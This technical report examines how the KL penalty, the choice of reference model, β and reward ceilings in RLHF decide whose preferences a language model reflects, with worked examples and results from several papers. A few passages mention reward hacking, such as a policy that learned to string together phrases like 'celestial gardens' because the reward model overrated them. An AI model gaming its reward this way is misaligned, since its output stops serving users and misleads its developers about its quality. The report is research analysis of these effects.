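Suppose 60% of labelers prefer reply $a$ and 40% prefer reply $b$, and the reward model captures this split exactly. The labelers' odds for $a$ are 1.5, and the optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the resulting share of $a$ for three reference models.

| β | Reference gives $a$ 10% | Reference gives $a$ 50% | Reference gives $a$ 90% |
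|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.156 | 60% | 93% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When the reference model gives $a$ 10% of the time, β = 1 leaves the majority badly underrepresented, β = 0.1 overrepresents it, and β ≈ 0.156 reproduces the labelers' 60% preference for $a$. If the reference model is evenly divided, β = 1 reproduces that preference. If it gives $a$ 90% of the time, no β can, because training always moves probability towards the higher-scoring reply, $a$, and so can't lower its share to 60%.

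A chatbot's reference model leans in different directions on different questions, so a developer who uses one β for all of them can't match the labelers on every question, even with a perfect reward model.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation. They assigned rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 to two outcomes and used a reference policy that produced the lower-reward outcome about 1.7% of the time and the higher-reward one about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the trained policy will switch from favoring the lower-reward outcome to favoring the higher-reward one as β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10. This supports the mathematics, but a language model chooses among vastly more outcomes, so the result doesn't show how closely a real chatbot follows the formula.

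### Preference matching in practice

Xiao and colleagues propose a method, *preference matching*, that would remove both effects. It replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, so that the developer maximizes the average of $r(y)-\log\pi(y)$. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

which gives $a$ 60% of the time and $b$ 40% in the example above. The reference model doesn't appear in the formula.

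OPT-1.3B, a small model, produced gibberish when trained with preference matching. Its perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. There are astronomically many possible strings of tokens, and almost all of them are meaningless. If the reward model gives each meaningless string a score that is only moderately low, together they still receive a lot of probability. In standard RLHF, only the reference model keeps their probability low.

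Their solution was to bring back the reference model as a filter. Replies with a reference probability above a threshold get the entropy reward, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. The reference model still determines which replies count as acceptable, though no longer how often the model gives each one. An opinion that the reference model rarely expresses could still fall below the threshold.

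Xiao and colleagues tested the filtered version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They spent 20% of the data on supervised fine-tuning, 40% on the reward model and 40% on PPO. For each test prompt, they generated two replies and compared how the tuned model and the reward model divided probability between them. The *preference matching divergence* is the average KL divergence between these two splits, and zero means a perfect match. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

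| β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |

The new method did better at every β, with a reduction of about 30% at β = 1. Only comparisons at the same β are fair, because in these experiments the researchers divided the reward by β and treated the result as the preferences to match, which gave each β a different target. Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 scored slightly better than preference matching at β = 1, but this doesn't show that a smaller β helps.

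Even the improved figures are still far from a match. A model that always gave a reply with only a 21% probability under the target distribution would score 1.57. At β = 1, preference matching followed the reward model more closely than standard RLHF did, but its output was less varied, with an entropy of 0.79 against 1.05, and its replies were more than twice as long.

Treating each reply as an opinion is also a problem. The reference model's split between two random replies was usually close to 0 or 100%, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. An extreme split between two replies might therefore be poor evidence of how often the model expresses the views in them.

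The same difficulty affects the formula for preference matching. Suppose there are 10 ways to word answer $a$ and 90 ways to word answer $b$, and labelers prefer any wording of $a$ to any wording of $b$ by 60 to 40. Each wording of $a$ gets 1.5 times the probability of each wording of $b$, but $b$ has nine times as many wordings, so the model gives answer $a$ 14% of the time. Standard RLHF produces the same result at β = 1 with a reference model that gives $a$ 10% of the time. Removing the reference model doesn't make the result neutral between opinions, because an opinion with more wordings gets more weight.

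### Giving variety its own coefficient

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty in two. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, rewards entropy with a coefficient α and penalizes replies that are unlikely under the reference model with a separate coefficient β. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

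Setting α = β gives standard RLHF. Setting α = 1 leaves the labelers' odds unamplified, and a small β then limits the reference model's influence. In the 60/40 example with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model gives $a$ about 55% of the time if the reference model gives it 10% of the time, and about 65% if the reference model gives it 90%. Standard RLHF can't come that close to 60% in both cases with a single β.

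To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They kept β at 0.1 and varied α from about 0.1 to 1.1. They then generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and measured variety in three ways. They compared numerical representations of the replies to measure differences in meaning, and GPT-4o mini judged how much the replies disagreed logically and how much their content differed.

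They compared the trained models with a DPO model whose output they varied by raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the probabilities of each next token. High temperatures increase variety but soon produce nonsense. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole replies. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures, which gave nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary temperature on all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried on six.

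When prompted for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member, for example, the DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4, it varied them more but began to insert stray code and non-words. Soft Preference Learning varied them with less damage to the text.

These experiments measured the variety of the model's replies, though, not whether they matched anyone's opinions. The best results also fell well short of proportional representation. Quality dropped at large α, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a value between β and 1, and they used twice β for their example stories. If β is 0.1, labelers split 80 to 20 and the reference model is evenly divided, that setting still leaves the minority's reply at about 0.1%. Few users would see it, although it would be a thousand times more common than under standard RLHF.

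GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead. In their work for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe majority sharpening and reference bias as separate problems and address both with one rule. The developer picks a score above which a reply counts as good, and a common good reply $z$ to serve as an anchor. Every good reply $y$ then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

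Rarer replies get a bonus that exactly cancels their rarity, so the optimal policy gives all good replies equal probability. This reportedly increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

Giving replies equal probability also fails to represent labelers proportionally. If both replies clear the threshold, a 60/40 split among labelers becomes 50/50, and so does a 95/5 split. A reply just below the threshold gets no bonus. Equal weighting may suit a chemist who wants many promising molecules, but on a political question it would give a fringe view that clears the threshold the same weight as a widely held one.

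### Would a different divergence help?

The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own replies. Many researchers associate it with concentrating on one option, and expect the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the other distribution's replies, to cover more options. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL for lost variety in reasoning models. Their method approximates forward KL by matching the policy to a reward-based target within each group of sampled solutions. On hard optimization puzzles, it raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers have overlooked alternative divergences as a remedy for lost variety.

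Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL penalty with any other *f*-divergence leaves reference bias in place. GX-Chen and colleagues add that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because β and the rewards still determine how concentrated the optimal policy is. They derive the optimal policy under this penalty, which gives each reply $y$ a probability of $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

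In the 60/40 example, their formula implies that if the reference model gives $a$ 90% of the time, forward KL can't bring its share down to 60% at any β. Reverse KL has the same limit. But if the reference gives $a$ 10% of the time and β is 0.01, forward KL leaves the minority's reply about 2% of the probability, while reverse KL leaves it practically none. Changing the divergence can therefore make the minority's reply disappear much more slowly as β falls, though it doesn't remove reference bias.

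### When a KL limit lowers average satisfaction

A model might serve people well without reproducing the split in their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore judges training methods by average utility, with each person's utility for a reply between 0 and 1. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the method can deliver as little as a tenth of what was possible.

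In the model used by Gölz and colleagues, a person with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ for two replies chooses $x$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $s$ determines how reliably people choose the reply they like more. Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but this report uses $s$ to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient, which is unrelated.

They prove that a limit on the policy's divergence from the reference model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $s$. (For a suitable KL coefficient, a penalty gives the same policy as a limit.) The proof uses three replies and two groups of people. With $s$ = 10, one can choose numbers like these:

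| Group | Share of people | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$. But because of the minority's enthusiasm for $b$, $b$ beats $c$ about 2.5 times in 10,000, compared with 2.2 times for $a$. If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model learns mostly from these rare wins and scores $b$ above $a$. Yet the average utility of $a$ is about 0.1, roughly 500 times the 0.0002 average for $b$.

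Without a KL limit, this mistake does no harm, because the reply with the highest score, $c$, is also the best reply. Now suppose that the reference model almost never gives $c$ and splits its replies evenly between $a$ and $b$. A KL limit of $\log 2$ is just large enough to move all the probability to either $a$ or $b$, but too small to make $c$ common. RLHF moves the probability to $b$, which scores higher than $a$, and nearly everyone is worse off than with $a$. Doubling $s$ and adjusting the groups to match raises the factor from 500 to several million.

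Here the 0.02% minority gets its favorite reply and the majority loses out, so a KL limit doesn't always work against minorities. The harm occurs because the reward model ranks the available replies wrongly and the limit rules out the reply the model ranks correctly.

Gölz and colleagues designed this case to be as bad as possible, and it requires labelers to compare replies that the reference model hardly ever writes. In ordinary RLHF, labelers mostly compare replies from the SFT model, which is often also the reference model. The researchers leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference model. Their result shows that a KL limit can do serious damage, but it doesn't show that such damage is common.

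They also show that the damage can be avoided with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which uses the comparisons directly instead of converting them to scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion is at most about $s/2$, or 5 in the example, whatever the reference model and the KL limit. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion.

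### Should a model reproduce the spread of opinion?

The case against preference collapse assumes that the model's replies should reflect the range of people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues support this with the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The decision could depend on whether customers favor the vegan dish 90 to 10 or oppose it 80 to 20. If the chain uses the model to simulate its customers, each reply represents one person, so the replies must match the split among customers to be accurate. But the chain could instead ask the model to estimate the split, which would take only one reply.

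Most users ask a question once and read one reply. Suppose that 60% of them want answer $a$, 40% want answer $b$, and the model can't tell who is who. Always giving $a$ satisfies 60% of users. Giving $a$ 60% of the time and $b$ 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because 36% want and get $a$, and 16% want and get $b$. Matching the split therefore lowers average satisfaction but spreads the disappointment across both groups. Whether that is a good trade is a question about fairness that the mathematics of the KL penalty can't settle.

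Some of the disagreement in preference data is noise. Slocum and colleagues report that labelers disagreed 37% of the time in their dataset, and that much of this was probably random error. They suggest that amplifying the majority can help in such cases, as taking a vote does, and that this may be why quality fell when they increased α. If labelers choose the correct answer to a factual question 60% of the time, a model that matches them is wrong 40% of the time. With an evenly divided reference model and β at 0.1, it would be wrong less than 2% of the time. But amplification increases errors if most labelers share a misconception.

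A user with a mathematics problem may only want the answer most likely to be right. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics datasets. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Extra variety helped only on hard ones, where the model needed several different attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a forward KL penalty worked worse than a reverse one on mathematics, probably because it kept too much randomness.

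None of this justifies near-unanimous answers on questions where people reasonably disagree. Slocum and colleagues worry that as language models become a major source of information, they could reinforce dominant views. Unlike a person, who influences a few acquaintances, a chatbot that always gives the same opinion may influence millions of people who never learn that others disagree.

A model can also prevent this by presenting several views in every reply, which may be better than varying the reply from one user to the next. For example, it could answer the question about income inequality by explaining all four proposals and the main arguments for each. If labelers preferred that reply, majority sharpening would make it nearly universal, and nearly every user would read about the minority views. A model that matched the survey with one-sided replies would give each user a single proposal,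 so 55% of users would read only about the minimum wage. A measure that counts only differences between replies would rate the second model as more diverse.

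## What does the choice of reference model carry into the result?

The KL penalty discourages the policy from changing how often it gives each kind of reply, and the reference model determines how large the penalty is for each change. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of reply with total probability $q$. A policy that gives only replies of that kind, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from it and incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/q)$.

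Under this rule, dropping a rare habit incurs a much smaller penalty than making it universal. If the reference model swears in 1% of its replies, a policy that never swears has a divergence of 0.01. If the reference model admits uncertainty in 1% of its replies, a policy that always does so has a divergence of about 4.6. If the reference model does so once in a million replies, the divergence rises to 13.8. When $q$ is zero, the penalty is infinite, so no finite reward can make the policy give that reply.

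Some replies are unreachable in practice, even though language models hardly ever give a reply a probability of exactly zero. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the policy produces, and Meta's longest PPO runs for Llama 2 produced about 200,000 each. A kind of reply that the policy initially gives once in a billion tries would almost certainly never come up for the reward model to score. This limit comes from the starting model, which is usually also the reference model.

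### What each candidate treats as normal

A pretrained model assigns high probability to whatever is common in the text its developer collected. When it is used as the reference, the KL penalty does little to discourage common misconceptions, insults and forum arguments, but strongly discourages a patient answer to a naive question if few people write such answers. The penalty therefore favors the habits of the people who write the most online. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use a pretrained model as the reference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In their ethics statement, they warn that crawled, uncurated text over-represents some viewpoints, including sexist and racist ones, though they cite other researchers for this and did not measure it themselves.

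An SFT model learns to imitate example replies, so using it as the reference makes the KL penalty favor the style of the people who wrote them. For Ouyang and colleagues, those people were about 40 contractors. Fine-tuning the reference can also sharply increase the penalty on behavior that was common in the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gives a blunt one-line answer 20% of the time and the SFT model does so 0.1% of the time, switching the reference from the first to the second raises the KL divergence of a policy that always answers bluntly from 1.6 to 6.9 nats.

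The example replies can also come from another language model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes reinforcement learning that began from a small Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The KL penalty against the first reference model therefore discouraged departures from DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning.

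An earlier RLHF checkpoint has already moved towards what labelers prefer. With this checkpoint as the reference, the KL penalty discourages the policy from undoing the changes from the previous round, including any reward hacking that the developers failed to notice.

A developer can also use two anchors at once. Besides the KL penalty from the SFT model, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text:

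$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining data and γ sets the strength of the term. Maximizing the term minimizes the forward KL divergence from the pretraining text to the policy, which discourages the policy from giving low probability to text that people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered the model's performance on public language benchmarks, and the models they called InstructGPT include it unless the paper says otherwise. The term is computed on ordinary documents, not on replies to users, so its effect on the opinions in those replies is hard to predict.

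### How resets move the anchor

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each time, the penalty drops to zero and the policy can move again. If training reaches the optimum before every reset, each round multiplies the previous probabilities by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescales them. After $n$ rounds with the same rewards,

$$\pi_n(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

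which is what a single run would aim at with a KL coefficient of $\beta/n$. A developer who reports β = 1 and resets the reference model three times has, in theory, trained with β = 0.25.

The developer can't detect this from the divergence in each round. In the table, the original reference model gives reply $a$ 1% of the time and another reply 99% of the time, labelers prefer $a$ by 80 to 20, and β is 1.

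| Round | Share of $a$ | Divergence from the previous round | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 39.3% | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 72.1% | 0.22 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 3.90 |

After four rounds, the policy's KL divergence from the original model is 2.73, though no step is larger than 0.22 and the first four add up to only about 0.52. Adding up the steps doesn't give a safe upper limit because KL divergence, unlike a true distance, can grow faster than the sum of its steps. To know how far the model has drifted, a developer has to keep the original model and measure against it.

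*Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The developers reset the reference model when progress stalled or validation scores fell. Although they set β to only 0.0001, they observed that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, and they argued that a fixed reference model penalizes useful changes. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on a set of programming-contest problems fell sharply. With resets, its scores kept improving, and it finished 14.7% above the original model on mathematics and 54.8% above it on logic puzzles.

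We can't credit these gains to the new reference models alone. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's internal state, and between runs the developers changed the training data, the reward, the number of replies per prompt and the length limit. In the third run, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and the developers fixed this by penalizing replies that didn't end properly. If they had made the policy the new reference model at that moment and left the reward unchanged, the KL penalty would have discouraged the model from unlearning the repetition.

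The resets did relatively little to change whose preferences the model followed, because the rewards came mainly from programs that check answers. With a reward model trained on human choices, each reset would amplify the majority's preference again. If the developer trains a new reward model between rounds, the exponents add up across the reward models, and the original model still has less influence on the result with each round.

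### Several reference models, or none

Combining reference models looks like a way to avoid depending on any one of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) compares a single reference model to a language student who has only ever had one teacher. A policy held to one model may pick up its quirks, and the developer wastes what other available models could contribute. The paper derives the optimal policy for a weighted sum of KL penalties. It has the usual form, but in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands the weighted geometric mean of the reference models,

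$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\propto\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. If two equally weighted models lean in opposite directions, one giving reply $a$ 90% of the time and the other 10%, their leanings cancel and the combined reference is evenly split.

But a geometric mean is zero whenever any of its factors is zero. A reply stays reachable only if *every* reference model can produce it, so adding models can only remove replies. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If one model gives $a$ half the time and the other gives it once in a million tries, the combined reference gives it about 0.1% of the time.

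With forward KL penalties, the combined reference is instead the ordinary weighted average, which in the same example gives $a$ about 25% of the time. This average keeps every reply that at least one model can produce. A developer who adds a reference model to include a neglected viewpoint could therefore fail completely with the usual penalty but succeed with the forward one. This follows from the mathematics, and the paper doesn't test it on language models.

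Other methods use no reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) prove in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that deleting the reference model from DPO's loss is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, as preference matching does. A developer who does this has in effect chosen a reference model that assigns equal probability to a clear sentence and a string of random tokens.

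Liu and colleagues compared DPO with and without a reference model on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each reply with one of its own and the score is adjusted for length. The SFT model scored 7.57, ordinary DPO scored 16.25, and DPO without the reference model scored 12.84. Replies were also about twice as long without the reference model as with it.

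Most reference-free methods replace the reference model with some other restraint. ORPO adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred replies, so it favors the habits of whoever wrote them. SimPO divides a reply's log probability by its length, which keeps length from dominating the comparison. But SimPO's loss doesn't penalize distance from an earlier model, so training may change any of the starting model's habits if doing so helps separate preferred from rejected replies.

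Developers of these methods have reported better results than DPO's, but such comparisons depend on the β used for DPO. ORPO scored 14.7 on the same benchmark, which is higher than the 13.42 of a published DPO model trained with β = 0.1 but lower than the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues obtained with β = 0.01. Part of the apparent advantage of removing the reference model came from comparisons with DPO policies that were held too close to a weak reference model.

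### Experiments that change the reference model

In most training runs the reference model is also the starting model, so it is hard to tell which of them caused an effect. Liu and colleagues separated the two. They trained two SFT models, one from the Mistral family and one called Tulu 2 that derives from Llama 2, and gave each a choice of three reference models. The data stayed the same, but they tuned β separately for each pairing. These are the best AlpacaEval 2 scores:

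| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B (SFT) | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Changing the reference model raised or lowered the final score by several points. A stronger reference model didn't always help. The Llama model scores 34.40 by itself, far above the other reference model, but it was the worst choice for training Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model has to resemble the model being trained, though they had no good way to measure resemblance.

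The Mistral model did best with a stronger related model as the reference and β at 1. When it served as its own reference, the best β was 0.01. With the stronger reference, it scored 20.25, just below the reference model's own 20.55. Plausibly, DPO was partly teaching it to imitate the reference model. If so, a developer who uses another company's chat model as a reference could import that company's choices about tone and refusals along with the model's quality. The benchmark measures only how well a reply compares with GPT-4's, so the experiment can't show whether the Mistral model picked up such choices.

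A second result shows that the reference model's ranking of replies can persist through training. Before training, the Mistral SFT model gave the better reply the higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs. After DPO at β = 0.1, the reward implied by the model's changes was higher for the better reply in 71.8% of pairs, but the model gave that reply the higher probability in only 49.5%. Training had raised the probability of the better replies relative to the worse ones, but rarely enough to reverse the model's original ranking.

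This is unsurprising, because at β = 0.1 a 90 to 10 preference shifts the log odds between two replies by 22, and a 32-token difference in length can cancel that shift if each token has a probability of one half. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the model's accuracy to 70.4%, but its benchmark score fell to 12.36. These rankings compare exact wordings, so they are again weak evidence about opinions.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) changes the reference model for a different purpose. It first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model as the reference for a fresh run. This changes how much each human comparison counts. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to

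$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each preference pair has a weight that sets how strongly it affects the policy's update. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, this weight starts at one half for every pair. If the reference model has already been tuned on preferences and the policy has not, the weight starts above one half for pairs where tuning moved the reference toward the labelers' ranking, and below one half where tuning moved it away. In one test, researchers split a preference dataset into halves, trained a reference model on each half, and then used each reference to train policies on both halves. Policies did better on AlpacaEval 2 when their reference model had been trained on the same half as they were.

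The reference model can affect how much weight each labeler's comparisons get, as well as which replies incur a small KL penalty. If labelers disagree and the first round of DPO mostly learned the majority's preferences, the minority's comparisons would probably start the second round with less weight. *Pre-DPO* tested reply quality, so it would not have detected this effect.

### Does human text deserve to be the starting point?

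Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a starting point that the reward updates, rather than as a restraint on the reward. They point out that the formula for the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, which combines a *prior* (what one believed before) with evidence to give a *posterior* (what one should believe afterwards). The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this reading, the KL penalty is part of what it means to update a language model on human preferences, not just a fix added to make reinforcement learning work.

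They argue that settling on a single best reply, as an unpenalized policy would, is wrong even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A model that keeps a whole distribution over replies can represent its uncertainty, and combining many samples can often give a better answer than taking the most probable one. They add that methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the KL term degenerates. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches the target distribution.

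Other alignment researchers object that staying close to the original text is only a means to an end. If one reply is the best, they say, the model should give it. If a user wants ten different drafts, the developer can reward each draft for differing from the previous ones, and they see no reason to expect Internet text to have the right kind of variety. They still think the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate, but they think a good enough reward would make it unnecessary.

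The disagreement is partly about what a language model is for. Someone who wants a model to choose actions has little reason to care how often people would have written each option, but this matters a lot to someone who wants a store of human knowledge or a predictor of what people would say, because departing from the original distribution makes the predictions worse. The disagreement is also about how good human feedback can become. If people can learn to judge whether a difficult answer is true, staying close to existing text is only a temporary aid. Otherwise, it may remain one of the few protections against a policy that learns to give answers that only sound right.

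The Bayesian reading doesn't settle which reference model to use, because any distribution can serve as a prior. An argument that collected human text is valuable supports using a pretrained reference model, but developers mostly use an SFT model, which a few dozen contractors or another language model may have shaped. The analogy also fits less well when β is below 1. At β = 0.1, the formula counts the labelers' evidence ten times, as if they had given the same verdict in ten independent surveys. Resetting the reference model and then training on the same reward model counts the evidence again. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

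### Staying near a model known to be safe

A more practical reason for using a reference model is that people have already tested it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison-based method that Gölz and colleagues later analysed. It gives this reason for a KL penalty, along with the familiar one about the accuracy of learned judgements, and says that in some situations it may be imperative to stay close to a "known safe policy".

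In their experiments on summarizing text, Munos and colleagues used the SFT model both as the reference and as an opponent. The policy was trained to write summaries that a judge would prefer to its opponent's. When trained only against the SFT model, it beat that model 94.3% of the time. Another policy trained against a mixture, weighted one-eighth towards the SFT model and the rest towards its own current version. It beat the SFT model 98.2% of the time and the first policy 83.7% of the time. The judge was another language model, and the methods weren't tuned separately. Still, the result suggests that a policy can far outperform a reference model while training keeps pulling it partly towards that model.

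However, staying close to the reference model is only a weak guarantee of safety. A dangerous reply, like the rare nonsense reply that a faulty reward model overrates, can become far more common with little increase in the KL divergence. Going from once in a million tries to once in a hundred adds only about 0.08. If the reward model scores a dangerous reply highly, the developer needs some other protection.

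Keeping the policy close to a biased reference model also preserves the bias, sometimes regardless of β. Suppose the reference model makes the doctor a man in 90% of its short stories. No single story is worse because its doctor is a man, so labelers who compare two stories at a time may score both versions equally. If they do, the optimal policy keeps the 90% proportion at any β above zero. The labelers might well object if they saw a hundred of the stories together, but they only see two at a time. To change the proportion, the developer has to change the reference model or reward sets of replies instead of single ones.

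## What does a ceiling on the reward decide?

A reward ceiling is designed to create ties like the one between the doctor stories. Under a cap of 5, replies that score 6 and 9 both earn 5, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds of producing each. Developers add ceilings to prevent reward hacking, but where they set the ceiling also determines how good a reply has to be before labelers' preferences stop counting.

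### Ways to reshape a score

*Hard clipping* is the simple cap, $\min(r,c)$. Some versions also set a floor at $-c$.

*Normalization* rescales the scores. One form is whitening, which Meta used for Llama 2. Another maps the scores onto the range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far. Either kind of rescaling has the same effect on the optimum as a change in β.

*Centering* a reply's score means subtracting $r_0$, the score of a baseline reply to the same prompt. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, so a raw score of 3 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. A centered score always measures how far the reply scores above or below the baseline. Centering alone doesn't change the optimal policy, because $r_0$ cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from another's.

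A *flattening curve* makes the baseline matter. Two common choices are the sigmoid and its logarithm:

$$u_{\text{sig}} = \sigma(r-r_0), \qquad u_{\text{log}} = \log\sigma(r-r_0)$$

The sigmoid is the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the reply to the baseline, so it stays between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid levels off at zero for good replies but keeps falling for bad ones.

### Why developers distrust high scores

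In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic reported that their reward model was less accurate at picking the better of two replies when both scored above some threshold, and that its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Excellent replies are hard to tell apart, rare in the training data and close together in score. They also trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, then optimized a policy against one and checked it with the other. The two models agreed early in training, but later the second gave the policy lower scores. The researchers still used the raw score as the reward, for simplicity, but admitted there was "no good reason" to do so.

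Reward errors among the highest-scoring replies matter most because the optimal policy weights each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which concentrates probability on those replies. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the consequences for an idealized reward model. If the reward model reverses the order of the best replies, the policy's win rate collapses as the policy moves away from the reference model. If it ranks the best 10% correctly but misgrades the rest, the win rate still comes close to the ideal once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

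Scoring a reply too high also does more damage than scoring it too low. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared PPO runs that used the lowest of several reward estimates with runs that used the highest. The runs using the lowest estimate sometimes learned more slowly at first but improved steadily, while those using the highest gradually got worse.

When Fu and colleagues asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace, a model trained on raw reward scores wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "celestial gardens". It had learned to string together words that the reward model scored highly.

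### Two earlier designs

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, limits the labels instead of the scores. A language model compares two replies under a written principle and estimates the probability that one is less harmful, and the reward model learns to reproduce that probability. When the labeling model reasoned step by step first, it usually concluded that one reply was better, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Training on these labels produced extreme replies. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so the developers used the narrower range.

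On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of 0.41. At β = 0.1, a gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored reply over the other by about $10^{20}$, while a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by 58. The clamp doesn't cap the scores themselves, because small gaps can add up along a chain of comparisons.

The clamp was at least partly a correction for overconfidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, the labeling model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and the developers used them unchanged. But they chose the 40–60% range based on how the trained models behaved rather than how often the labels were right. If the labeling model was right 80% of the time, a 60% limit understated its accuracy.

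Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid curve from a definition. They call a reply good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen baseline reply, which has probability $\sigma(r-r_0)$. They want the trained model to favor the reference model's replies in proportion to their chance of being good:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)^{1/\beta}$$

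RLHF with a reward $u$ leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(u(y)/\beta)$. The two expressions match when $u=\log P(\text{good})$, which is the log-sigmoid of the centered score.

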